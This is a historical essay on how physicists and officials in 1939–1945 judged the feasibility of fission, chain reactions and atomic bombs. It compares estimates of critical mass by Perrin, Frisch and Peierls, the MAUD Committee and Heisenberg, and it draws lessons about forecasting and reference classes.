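At the end of January 1939, Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read in a newspaper that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He soon told his colleague Robert Oppenheimer, the theorist who later directed the design of the atomic bombs. Oppenheimer said fission was impossible and gave theoretical reasons.

In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Luis Alvarez* (1967), Alvarez recalled that Oppenheimer at first rejected fission because of the energy barrier that an electrically charged piece must overcome to leave a nucleus. The argument was plausible because, in four decades of experiments, physicists had seen nothing larger than an alpha particle come out. Alvarez and his colleague Kenneth Green then bombarded uranium with neutrons, found the large electrical pulses that heavy fragments should produce, and invited Oppenheimer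 to look. By Alvarez's account, Oppenheimer took less than fifteen minutes to accept fission, suggest that it probably released neutrons, and raise the possibility of power and bombs.

Later in the interview, Alvarez was less sure whether Oppenheimer had mentioned bombs that day or only a sudden release of energy. Letters from the time show that Oppenheimer was at least thinking about bombs soon afterwards. Badash and colleagues cite one that brought the news to physicists in Illinois and mentioned explosives. In another, from February, he speculated that a small cube of a uranium compound might "blow itself to hell". Oppenheimer told Voices of the Manhattan Project that there had been romantic talk of a "Mojave Experiment" ever since the discovery of fission.

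Alvarez had already learned by telegram that Frisch had seen the same pulses, so Oppenheimer had used theory to reject an observation. The barrier exists, but in uranium it is low enough for a neutron to cause fission. Oppenheimer was wrong about what was physically possible, and he could correct himself so quickly because an experiment produced a clear result the same day.

No experiment had yet shown whether fission released neutrons, and Teller recalled for Web of Stories that nobody knew at the end of January. Rutherford's old energy balance could therefore still seem to apply. On 11 February the magazine Science News Letter reported that producing enough neutrons to split a uranium nucleus took more energy than the split released, because most of the neutrons were wasted. This was true only if every neutron had to come from an outside source.

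### Fermi's ten percent

Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about neutrons from fission, in case Germany built a bomb. Around the beginning of February he asked Rabi, who was at Columbia with Fermi, to pass this on. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Rabi could not say what Fermi had meant, so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask.

Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that physicists could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him that chance of dying.

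The account of this exchange in Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940* depends on his memory. He dictated these recollections about twenty years later, after Fermi had died, so the exact words may be unreliable, but other evidence supports the general picture. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that Fermi roughly calculated the size of the hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan, then decided such an explosion would never happen because fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons.

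Retellings tend to change what Fermi was asked. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Rabi asks Fermi whether nuclear chain reactions are "the real deal", and Fermi replies "Nuts!" In Szilard's version, Rabi had brought a request for secrecy, and Fermi may have been rejecting that request as much as the physics. Fermi's ten percent estimate concerned neutrons and a chain reaction in uranium, not a bomb, and he attached no date to it.

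Writers still disagree about whether ten percent was a bad forecast. Two writers on AI risk use the story as an example of expert error, but *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to them, argues that it may have been a minor failure or none at all. Things with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten, and nobody can tell whether Fermi was well calibrated without a fair sample of his other predictions. On this view, he made a reasonable estimate but described it badly.

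A reader's comment on the essay objects that the wording matters as much as the number. If experts say "remote" when they privately mean ten percent, their listeners can't distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one, and the forecast is as useless to them as a wrong one. The same reader adds that less than four years before Fermi ran a chain reaction, he thought one was probably impossible. He lacked most of the information he needed, and that would have been just as true if he had said one in a hundred thousand.

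A single outcome is only a little evidence of how good Fermi's 10 percent estimate was. An agnostic colleague who had said 50 percent would have done better, giving the actual result five times the probability Fermi gave it. One who had dismissed the idea and said one in a thousand would have done far worse, giving it a hundredth of Fermi's probability.

Fermi's estimate of ten percent looks too low for the first step, the release of neutrons. He knew the same physics as Szilard, who thought it very likely as soon as he heard of fission, and Oppenheimer, who thought it probable within minutes of seeing the pulses. Ten percent is easier to defend for the second step, because a chain reaction also needs enough of those neutrons to cause further fissions. Even the Chicago reactor, with much purer materials than anyone had in 1939, only just brought k above 1.

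Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at one in ten, but he called it "remote", and that word did more harm than the number because it made the chance seem too small to justify precautions. Szilard said that they both wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing the possibility down and for Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi was nonetheless already setting up an experiment to look for neutrons from fission.

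### Counting the neutrons

The experimenters used neutrons to split uranium, so they had to distinguish the neutrons released by fission from the ones they had supplied. Szilard and Zinn bombarded uranium with slow neutrons and looked for fast ones, which could only have come from fission. On 3 March they found about two for each neutron that the uranium absorbed. Fermi and Anderson had trouble at first because their own source gave off fast neutrons, but they borrowed Szilard's and confirmed the result with a different design. In Paris, Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski reached the same conclusion independently and published first. On 22 April they reported 3.5 neutrons per fission.

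The true average is about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so the New York figure was too low and the Paris figure too high. To sustain a chain reaction, at least half the neutrons must split another nucleus if each fission releases two, but fewer than a third must if it releases 3.5. Weart writes that the count of two made a chain reaction appear "only barely possible".

That was enough for George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, to offer the U.S. Navy a briefing from Fermi in mid-March. Like Fermi in February, Pegram thought success unlikely, but he wrote that physicists had to explore the chance of releasing "a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive". He thought even a small chance was reason to warn the government.

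It is harder to say how far Fermi had changed his mind. A few days later he agreed to delay publishing the neutron results, and Badash and colleagues treat this as a change of position. But Szilard remembered Fermi still arguing for publication and giving way only because he was outvoted. When news came that the French had published, Fermi wanted to publish too.

The Paris count had a much larger effect in Europe. Within about a week, a physicist in Göttingen had given a talk on a "uranium burner", two chemists in Hamburg had written to the German War Office about an explosive, and officials in Berlin had held a conference and decided to secure all the uranium in the country. The British government began trying to buy uranium from Belgium. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb that could destroy a city. The Paris count was the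 less accurate of the two, but it was wrong only about the size of the margin, and both counts correctly showed that a chain reaction was not ruled out.

American funders were harder to persuade. Szilard had assumed that money would be easy to find once he showed that fission released neutrons. The Navy told him in the summer that its rules left it almost no way to fund such work, and in October Union Carbide refused to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite. By his account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

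### Bohr's industrial objection

Bohr had meanwhile found a reason to doubt that a bomb was practical. In February he argued that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare isotope uranium-235. If he was right, natural uranium was a poor explosive, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to separate uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, from uranium-238. That would be hard because the two isotopes are chemically the same and differ in mass by little more than one percent. It would be another year before anyone separated enough even to test Bohr's idea.

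Badash and colleagues describe a discussion in Princeton on 16 April, at which Bohr, Wigner, the theorist John Wheeler and others considered whether a bomb could be built. Bohr said no, because it was preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. Wheeler retold the story in *Bohr in America* in 1996, dating it 16 March and having Bohr begin, "Yes, a bomb could be made". The versions differ on whether Bohr called the bomb impracticable or just an enormous undertaking, but he clearly thought it was physically possible. At an American Physical Society meeting at the end of April, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory.

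Bohr's 1939 judgment of the scale of the effort was remarkably good, although "entire efforts" was an exaggeration, since the United States was also fighting a world war. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bombs, cost about two billion dollars and, as Wheeler pointed out, drew on the United States, Britain and Canada. Engineers separated uranium-235 on an industrial scale at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

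He was wrong to treat the scale as a reason it would not happen. That depended on how much a government would be willing to spend, a political question on which nuclear physics gave him no special insight. The answer also changed quickly. Europe was at war less than five months later, and many of the physicists who pressed for a bomb project did so because they feared that Germany would build one first.

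No government had to commit to the full cost at the start, either. The U.S. Navy's first offer, in 1939, was $1,500. A government committee promised $6,000 for graphite that October, and Columbia received a $40,000 contract in late 1940. Badash and colleagues remark that history might have been different if anyone could have predicted the eventual cost of $2 billion. Bohr saw the size of the task more clearly than the people who started it, and they may have found it easier to begin because they didn't know how large it was.

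Bohr's argument also covered only one route to a bomb. In 1940 physicists realised that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new element, later named plutonium, which would probably also split and which chemists could separate by ordinary methods. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Bohr's reasoning had the same kind of gap as Rutherford's, but this hardly affected his estimate, because making plutonium also took a major industrial effort, including several huge reactors.

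### Advice to governments

G. P. Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College in London, read the French paper of 22 April and gave a source of power an even chance and an explosive a far lower one. He still thought that even a slim possibility of an explosive called for investigation. His warning led to the attempt to buy Belgian uranium, and he began his own experiments.

The government's senior advisers were more sceptical. Henry Tizard, its chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who usually disagreed with Tizard, had his friend Winston Churchill write to the Secretary of State for Air with the same advice. When war came in September, officials found it easy to turn to other things, and British uranium research nearly stopped.

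Lindemann had accepted for years that atomic energy existed, but he became doubtful just as the means of releasing it appeared. Under his influence Churchill had written in 1924 of "a bomb no bigger than an orange" that might destroy a whole block of buildings, according to Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*. The International Churchill Society (2022) quotes a 1931 article, also written with Lindemann's help, in which Churchill said that scientists had no doubt this gigantic source of energy existed. By August 1941 Lindemann had changed his mind again and was urging Churchill to support atomic research.

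Even Szilard, who was trying to alarm governments, overestimated how heavy an atomic bomb would be. An aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, but in March 1939 he wrote to a colleague that a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. He repeated the point more cautiously in the letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted for Albert Einstein, dated 2 August 1939. He wrote that a single bomb brought in by boat might destroy a whole port, but that such bombs "might very well prove to be too heavy for transportation by air".

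The mistake did little damage. Szilard had worded it as a possibility, and even a bomb that had to be carried by boat was frightening enough to justify the letter's main requests, which were an official contact for the physicists and help in securing uranium. Tizard's error did more harm because he concluded that the work could be neglected.

### Which question each judgment answered

The table below sorts the judgments of 1939 by the three senses of feasibility. The last row gives the view that Badash and colleagues found common among nuclear physicists that year.

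| Judgment | Sense of feasibility | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer: fission is impossible | Physically possible | Trusted a theoretical barrier over a reported observation |
| Fermi: ten percent for a chain reaction | Physically possible | Probably too low, and misleadingly worded |
| Bohr: a bomb would take a whole country | Achievable by known methods | Right about the effort, wrong to assume that nobody would make it |
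| Thomson: even odds for power, much lower for a bomb | Achievable by known methods | No clear error, since he still wanted the bomb investigated |
| Tizard and Lindemann: no bomb | Achievable by known methods | Took the lack of a known method as a reason to stop looking |
| Einstein letter: perhaps too heavy for an aircraft | Achievable by known methods | Overestimated the weight, but hedged |
| Many physicists: a bomb is a task for the next generation | Achievable by a given date | Too late by decades |

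Physicists corrected their mistakes about nature within hours or weeks because the experiments were small and quick. They could not test so easily whether a separation plant would work, and doubts about methods lasted much longer. In the summary of the period hosted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Smyth recalled an "instinctive feeling" among many scientists that atomic power might never be realised.

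Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist in Birmingham, shared those doubts in June 1939. He had written a paper on critical mass and hesitated to publish it, in case it drew attention to something dangerous. He published it because he thought a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and separating enough uranium-235 was improbable. He reversed his view of the bomb by the spring of 1940, after he and Frisch calculated how little uranium-235 it would need.

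## Estimates of the critical mass, Allied and German

Peierls's 1939 paper explained how to calculate a critical mass but gave no figure, because physicists had only rough values for how readily uranium splits and how many neutrons it releases. Between May 1939 and August 1945, physicists on both sides of the war offered figures ranging from 600 grams to 40 tonnes.

Each estimate was in effect a forecast, because nobody yet had enough pure uranium-235 to test it. A government that trusted the estimate could judge whether a bomb would fit in an aircraft and roughly how much material its factories would have to produce. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value for uranium-235 as about 46 kilograms. Critical mass depends on conditions as well as on the material, so small differences between the estimates mean little.

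| Date | Author | Material assumed | Estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin | Natural uranium oxide | About 40 tonnes, or 12 with a surround | A bomb looked far too heavy for an aircraft |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Uranium-235 | About 0.6 kg | Britain set up the MAUD Committee |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Uranium-235 | 10 kg | American officials asked their own scientists to check the figure |
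| November 1941 | Committee of the US National Academy of Sciences | Uranium-235 | 2 to 100 kg | The United States expanded its programme |
| February 1942 | German Army Ordnance, author unknown | Disputed: uranium-235 or plutonium | 10 to 100 kg | None known, as the Army was already giving up the project |
| 6 August 1945 | Werner Heisenberg, at Farm Hall | Uranium-235 | About 2 tonnes | None, and he presented a better calculation eight days later |

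### From tonnes to kilograms

Francis Perrin, a French physicist, published the first numerical estimate in May 1939. Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, reports it as about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide, or 12 tonnes if another material surrounded the oxide. Perrin assumed natural uranium, which is more than 99 percent uranium-238. A bomb that heavy would have had to be carried by ship, which fits the warning about weight in the letter Szilard drafted for Einstein that summer.

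No quantity of natural uranium would have been enough for a bomb, so a more careful version of Perrin's calculation would not have brought anyone much closer to the truth. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published an article comparing a chain reaction in uranium to a volcanic eruption. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, point out that natural uranium cannot explode like this.

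Around February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Frisch had moved to Birmingham, where Peierls taught, in the summer of 1939, and he knew Bohr's argument that slow neutrons split only that isotope. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) puts the conversation in January, a few days after Peierls had received a letter from Perrin about the critical mass of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls put rough values into Peierls's formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams for uranium-235.

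Perrin's figure was more than 60,000 times larger than Frisch and Peierls's. Part of that gap came from an error by Frisch and Peierls, but even the modern value of 46 kilograms is nearly 900 times smaller than Perrin's figure. The estimate fell because Frisch and Peierls left out uranium-238, which wastes most of the neutrons that hit it. Anyone who had taken Perrin's answer as the critical mass of "uranium" would have concluded that an atomic bomb was impractical, much as readers of Rutherford's speech mistook a limit on accelerators for a limit on atomic energy.

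Frisch could ask his question without a new experiment because Bohr's argument was already a year old and Peierls had published his formula the previous autumn. Bohr had dismissed the separation of uranium-235 without estimating how much a bomb would need.

### The guess behind 600 grams

The estimate of 600 grams was about 77 times too low. Reed traces the error to one input, the value Frisch and Peierls assumed for how readily neutrons split uranium-235. They had to guess it because nobody had yet isolated even a gram of the isotope.

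Two recent papers fault the Frisch-Peierls estimate but defend parts of the calculation behind it. Pearson's *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) calls the result a "gross underestimate" and the guess far too high, but argues that the choice was "not unreasonable at the time". Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) also finds the estimate far too low, but considers the analysis "fundamentally sound". The two verdicts are not quite independent, since Pearson thanks Reed for a critical reading of the manuscript, but they concern different parts of the calculation, the guessed input and the reasoning that turned it into a critical mass.

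This affects how much blame the error deserves. A single measurement could correct the guess without changing the rest of the analysis. Perrin's estimate was harder to correct because it was based on the wrong material, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed that.

Frisch and Peierls were right to warn the British government, and they would have done so even with the correct figure. They were alarmed because a bomb now looked small enough to be practical and because German physicists might be thinking along the same lines, and both reasons would have held at the modern estimate of 46 kilograms. Their low figure misled them mainly about the industrial task, since a factory would have had to run 77 times as long as they thought to produce enough material for one bomb.

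They were also lucky that their estimate was too low. If it had been too high by the same factor, it would have been about 3.5 tonnes. A bomb would then have looked nearly as impractical as it had to Perrin's readers, and they would have had much less reason to write to anyone.

### The memorandum and the MAUD report

Frisch and Peierls wrote a three-page summary for officials and a seven-page technical appendix. In the summary, they estimated that a bomb would probably be as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite, a figure Reed calls very conservative, and predicted that the explosion would probably cover the centre of a big city. They also warned that radiation would kill many civilians, and that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They thought it quite possible that Germany was already working on such a bomb. If so, they wrote, the only effective reply would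 be to threaten Germany with a similar one.

The estimate of the critical mass was therefore only part of what made the memorandum useful. An official who could not follow the physics could still learn from a few pages what the weapon would do, why another country might build it, and what Britain might do in response. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt covered much less of this and was not based on an estimate of the critical mass.

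Mark Oliphant, by then head of physics at Birmingham, forwarded Frisch and Peierls's memorandum to Tizard, who had not believed in 1939 that anyone could make a bomb. Tizard asked G. P. Thomson to convene a committee, code-named MAUD, which included Chadwick. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on it because they were refugees from enemy territory, but Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants.

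The MAUD Committee put the critical mass at ten kilograms in the summer of 1941, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. This was some 17 times the figure in the memorandum but still less than a quarter of the modern value. The committee expected that existing aircraft could carry a bomb of this size and that one could be ready in about two years. The Hiroshima bomb came just over four years later. The committee also dismissed producing plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

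American scientists had been slower to recognize that a bomb would need fast neutrons. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, note that in May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons, although Americans had access to the MAUD meetings. Frisch and Peierls had explained the need for fast neutrons more than a year earlier. The committee's next report, in July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research.

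Bush received a draft of the MAUD report a few days later. He went back to the Academy with a narrower request, this time telling Compton to address the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to check the British results. Smyth's official history quotes the committee's answer, from November 1941, that the critical mass could hardly be less than 2 kilograms or more than 100. The committee attributed the wide range chiefly to uncertainty about how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, which Frisch and Peierls had essentially been forced to guess.

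As a forecast, this was the best of the Allied estimates before 1942. Its range included the modern value and showed Bush how uncertain the scientists were. It was still precise enough to act on, since an aircraft could carry even 100 kilograms of uranium.

### German figures, 1939 to 1942

German Army Ordnance, which developed weapons, recruited Werner Heisenberg in September 1939 to find out whether fission had military uses. Heisenberg had won a Nobel Prize for helping to found quantum mechanics and was the most prominent physicist left in Germany. In December he reported that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any existing one, and that the uranium-235 would have to be almost pure.

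Heisenberg had thus named the right material about two months before Frisch put his question to Peierls, but he did not ask how much of it a bomb would need. According to Popp, de Klerk and Reed, his 42-page report on reactors gave the explosive half a page, a vague account of a reactor that explodes. Gottstein (2016) reports in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz later went through Heisenberg's calculations from 1939 and 1940 in detail and found that he had stopped just before the step that would have given a critical mass.

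Several figures nevertheless went around under his name. Gottstein, who worked at Heisenberg's institute after the war and writes in his defence, collects them:

- Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, recalled that Heisenberg had told him around 1942 that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough.
- Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, remembered a figure of 50 kilograms.
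- At a meeting on 4 June 1942, Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple.

These figures all come from recollections or reports of conversation. The only wartime figure on paper is in an anonymous survey of the uranium project that Army Ordnance produced in February 1942. It put the necessary quantity at 10 to 100 kilograms.

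Historians disagree about what that figure referred to. Gottstein takes it as an estimate for uranium-235 that probably came from Heisenberg. In 1989 the historian Mark Walker used it as evidence that German and Allied scientists were reaching similar conclusions. Logan (1999), in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, objects that the figure was a speculation in parentheses about plutonium, which nobody in Germany had produced. According to Logan, the main text of the survey instead described an unworkable bomb in the form of a reactor weighing many tons.

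The figure may not have been based on any calculation. Popp, de Klerk and Reed found that the technical part of the survey drew on 140 secret reports, but its only material on the physics of an explosive was early work by Heisenberg and a younger theorist, Paul Müller, on an exploding reactor. We can tell from the figure that somebody in the German project thought tens of kilograms plausible, but not who that was or how they arrived at it.

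Whatever its origin, the German range was almost the same as the one Compton's committee had given three months earlier. If it referred to uranium-235, it was correct, while the 600-gram estimate that had started the British programme was far off.

The German scientists also gave their government a reasonable estimate of how long a bomb would take. In June 1942 they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they could not build one in less than three to five years with the resources they had, according to *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)* (German History in Documents and Images). The United States took about three years from that date, with far more money and people. Popp, de Klerk and Reed consider Heisenberg "entirely correct" that Germany could not have produced a uranium bomb during the war.

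Heisenberg went wrong when he extended this conclusion to other countries. By Gottstein's account, he thought by 1941 that a bomb was probably beyond the means of Germany's enemies too, but he had no good evidence for that. Whether they could build one depended on how much the United States was able and willing to spend, which was also the weak point in Bohr's industrial objection.

### Two tons at Farm Hall

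In July 1945 the British interned ten German scientists, including Heisenberg and Hahn, at a country house near Cambridge called Farm Hall and listened to them through hidden microphones. On the evening of 6 August, a British officer told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner.

Heisenberg did not believe the report. He asked whether it had mentioned uranium, and when the others said no, he suggested that "some dilettante in America" had made the story up. He could not imagine that the Americans had obtained the two tons of uranium-235 that he said a bomb would need. Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would do. Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself for the moment, and admitted that they did not know whether a bomb needed 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms.

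A fuller news broadcast at nine o'clock removed any doubt that the bomb was real. On 14 August Heisenberg gave the other scientists a lecture on how it worked. Gottstein calls the theory in the lecture correct, while Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), says that Heisenberg had a better calculation by then but still did not give an accurate estimate. The two may be judging different things, since a sound theory can give a poor number, as Frisch and Peierls's did in 1940.

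Heisenberg's estimate of two tons, the most notorious German mistake, was about 43 times the modern value. That is a smaller factor of error than the one in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. But Frisch and Peierls had a method and one bad input, while Heisenberg could not explain how he had arrived at his figure or defend it against Hahn's.

The transcripts are difficult evidence. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British transcribed only the passages they thought important, and wiped and reused the recording discs. Apart from a few passages in German, only the English translation survives. Wellerstein, in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), adds that there are some signs the scientists knew about the microphones. He also notes that Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate group of reactor experiments, said almost nothing that evening,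 so the conversation is a poor guide to what he knew.

The transcripts are more reliable on the critical mass than this suggests. The listeners cared most about what the Germans knew of bomb-building, so they had good reason to record Heisenberg's exchange with Hahn carefully, and a translation error is unlikely to have turned 50 kilograms into two tons. The exchange is good evidence that Heisenberg had no settled figure in August 1945. It is much weaker evidence of what he had known in 1942, and hardly any evidence of why he had never settled on a figure. The German scientists had just lost a war and then learned that their rivals had done what they had thought impossible, so they had strong reasons to explain themselves in a flattering way.

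### Competing explanations

Paul Lawrence Rose, a historian at Pennsylvania State University, believed that Heisenberg had made a basic scientific error and kept to it throughout the war. In a letter that Nature printed with Logan's, Rose wrote that Heisenberg had misunderstood the critical mass and calculated it as tons of uranium-235. He cited the Farm Hall transcripts and German reports on an exploding reactor, including two by a member of Heisenberg's team. He also cited Charles Frank, a British wartime intelligence officer who had published the transcripts and had explained the error to Walker in a 1985 interview. Rose and Logan accused Walker of suppressing this evidence.

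Rose's explanation accounts well for the two-ton estimate but not for the smaller ones. Logan's reading of the 1942 survey explains one of these, if the survey's figure was for plutonium. It doesn't explain Hahn's 50 kilograms, which referred to uranium-235. Hahn mentioned that figure at once, in front of witnesses, in the same conversation that Rose relied on. If Heisenberg had always believed the critical mass was measured in tons, it is hard to see where Hahn got the figure.

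Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, drew a different conclusion from the same transcripts. In *The German Uranium Project* (Bethe, 2000), he argued that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945 and so could not have been working on a bomb. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes his view that Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried". Popp and de Klerk, citing Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who published an annotated edition of the transcripts, similarly write that Heisenberg's first attempt at the calculation at Farm Hall was a disaster, which showed that he had never done it before.

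Bethe's explanation fits more of the evidence than Rose's. Someone who had never done the calculation might well have given different rough figures to different people, and Heisenberg produced a respectable theory in only eight days once he had a reason to. He also told the others at Farm Hall that he had never worked out the figure, because he had not believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Meyer and Schwarz also found that he stopped short of a number in 1940, which supports Bethe's explanation.

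Meyer suggested that Heisenberg knew the true value and named an outdated figure on purpose. The German scientists thought they were ahead of the Allies and hoped to trade their knowledge, so Heisenberg may not have wanted to reveal the true value in front of a British officer. Gottstein prefers a simpler account, in which Heisenberg had only ever made a rough estimate and had not thought about it for three years. Gottstein's account is more convincing, because Meyer's requires Heisenberg to have improvised a deception and then revealed the true value in a lecture eight days later.

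Walker puts less weight on the calculation. In his view, the Germans knew in principle how a bomb would work and concluded that they could not build one before the war ended. He thinks much of the confusion at Farm Hall came from the lack of detailed news and from a desperate wish to believe that the Americans had not completely outdone them. This explanation is plausible for the first few hours, when Heisenberg was looking for reasons to doubt the report, but less plausible for his estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235, because calculating it did not require news from the BBC.

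Walker wrote that nobody in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed (2025), in a review of *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, rejects the comparison. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum, the MAUD report and the report of Compton's committee had all covered the critical mass, the power of the explosion, the effects of radiation and the practical engineering, and the Germans had nothing equivalent. Reed is right, but he also thinks Heisenberg's understanding made little difference to the outcome, because Germany had no real chance of building a bomb. That supports Walker's main point.

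Manfred Popp, a physicist who once headed the Karlsruhe research centre, and Piet de Klerk argued in 2023 that the Germans had held back. They listed a dozen odd features of the German project. In 1940, for example, the chemist Paul Harteck asked for all the available uranium for a reactor experiment and received 185 kilograms. In 1942 Speer offered to build large cyclotrons, which physicists needed to study plutonium, and Heisenberg declined. All of these oddities slowed the project, and Popp and de Klerk concluded that this could not be a coincidence. They believed that Heisenberg, and to some extent Army Ordnance, avoided any success that might tempt politicians to order a bomb.

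Heisenberg said something close to this after the war, when he told an interviewer that his group had been "very much afraid" of someone deciding to pursue the atomic bomb. But by then he had good reason to present himself this way, and the pattern has a more ordinary explanation. Scientists who did not expect a bomb during the war would also have neglected bomb physics, and an army that did not expect one would have given the project too little uranium. Not everyone in the project wanted to hold back, either. Physics Today quotes the wartime physicist Erich Bagge, who complained in his Farm Hall diary that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help isolate uranium-235.

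Popp and de Klerk were more cautious when they returned to the subject with Reed in 2026. The three still maintain that the Germans never tried to build a bomb and so cannot be said to have failed. But they say only that the scientists' motive may have been to keep their distance from a brutal regime, and they add, "We will never know."

Several of these explanations are compatible. Heisenberg could have understood the principle of a bomb, as Walker says, but never worked out the critical mass, as Bethe says. He may have skipped the calculation because he had already decided that separating the uranium would take too long. This accounts for most of the evidence without assuming a hidden strategy or a mistaken calculation that nobody has found. He may also have been glad to have a reason not to try, as he said at Farm Hall, but there is no way to check this.

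### What each side did with its number

Each estimate prompted the British and the Americans to seek a better one. The estimate of 600 grams led to a committee, and the committee's estimate of ten kilograms led Bush to order a check. By 1942 measurements had replaced the original guess. That year American physicists measured more accurately how neutrons interact with uranium-235 and revised the estimate of the critical mass again, as *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* recounts.

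The German estimate of February 1942 led to nothing. The survey that contained it listed a uranium or plutonium explosive as one of three areas for future work, but put it after building a working reactor and said that nobody could yet reliably assess its prospects. Army Ordnance had decided to return the project to civilian control before the survey appeared. Heisenberg continued his reactor experiments and spent much of his time on cosmic rays and elementary particle theory.

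Popp and colleagues regard the lack of a German counterpart to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum as the greatest obstacle to a bomb programme, because officials had no scientific basis for deciding to spend heavily. That may overstate how much such a memorandum would have mattered. Even with an accurate one, Germany would still have faced an industrial task that it probably could not complete in time, and Popp and colleagues themselves consider it reasonable that the Army never seriously pursued a bomb.

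But an estimate that is too low is more likely to be corrected than one that is too high, because it encourages people to do the experiments that will expose it. An estimate that is too high, or no estimate at all, gives them no reason to look again. The Germans did not need to know the critical mass as long as they were only deciding whether to build a bomb themselves, but they also needed it to judge what the Americans might do. At Farm Hall Heisenberg recalled that an official had asked him about a year earlier whether the United States could have a uranium bomb ready to drop on Dresden. In one telling he had answered no, "with complete conviction", and in another he had said that it was absolutely possible.

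## Why reference classes failed for a threshold phenomenon

Rutherford, Bohr and Heisenberg judged atomic energy from the physics and engineering they knew. Many forecasters today would instead start by counting how often similar hopes had come true. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out this method, later called the outside view, in the 1970s. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases, finds the base rate of the outcome in that class, and adjusts it, usually only a little, for whatever is special about the new case.

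Kahneman liked to illustrate the method with one of his own failures. He was on a team in Israel writing a school course on decision-making, and its members guessed they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert said about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. Its members had imagined the work going more or less to plan, whereas the earlier teams' results reflected the illnesses, quarrels and delays that nobody plans for.

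Experiments also support the use of comparison classes. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, Welton Chang and colleagues gave some participants less than an hour of training that included how to look for comparison classes. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than the untrained ones. The training also taught other techniques, so comparison classes can account for only part of the improvement.

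### The classes available in 1935

A forecaster who wanted to apply the outside view to atomic energy in 1935 had at least four classes to choose from.

| Reference class | Record by 1935 | Forecast it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactions that physicists had induced | None had returned the energy spent on it | Practically no chance of useful power |
| Proposed new sources of energy | Some great successes and many failures | Unlikely but possible |
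| Explosives | All chemical, within a fairly narrow range of strength | A somewhat stronger explosive at best |
| All matter on Earth | No known chain reaction in the planet's history | No chance at all |

Induced nuclear reactions were the obvious reference class, and Rutherford's energy balance explained why their record as an energy source was so poor. But the class already contained an exception, because Fermi's group had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. That experiment looked like all the others in a tally of energy gained and lost.

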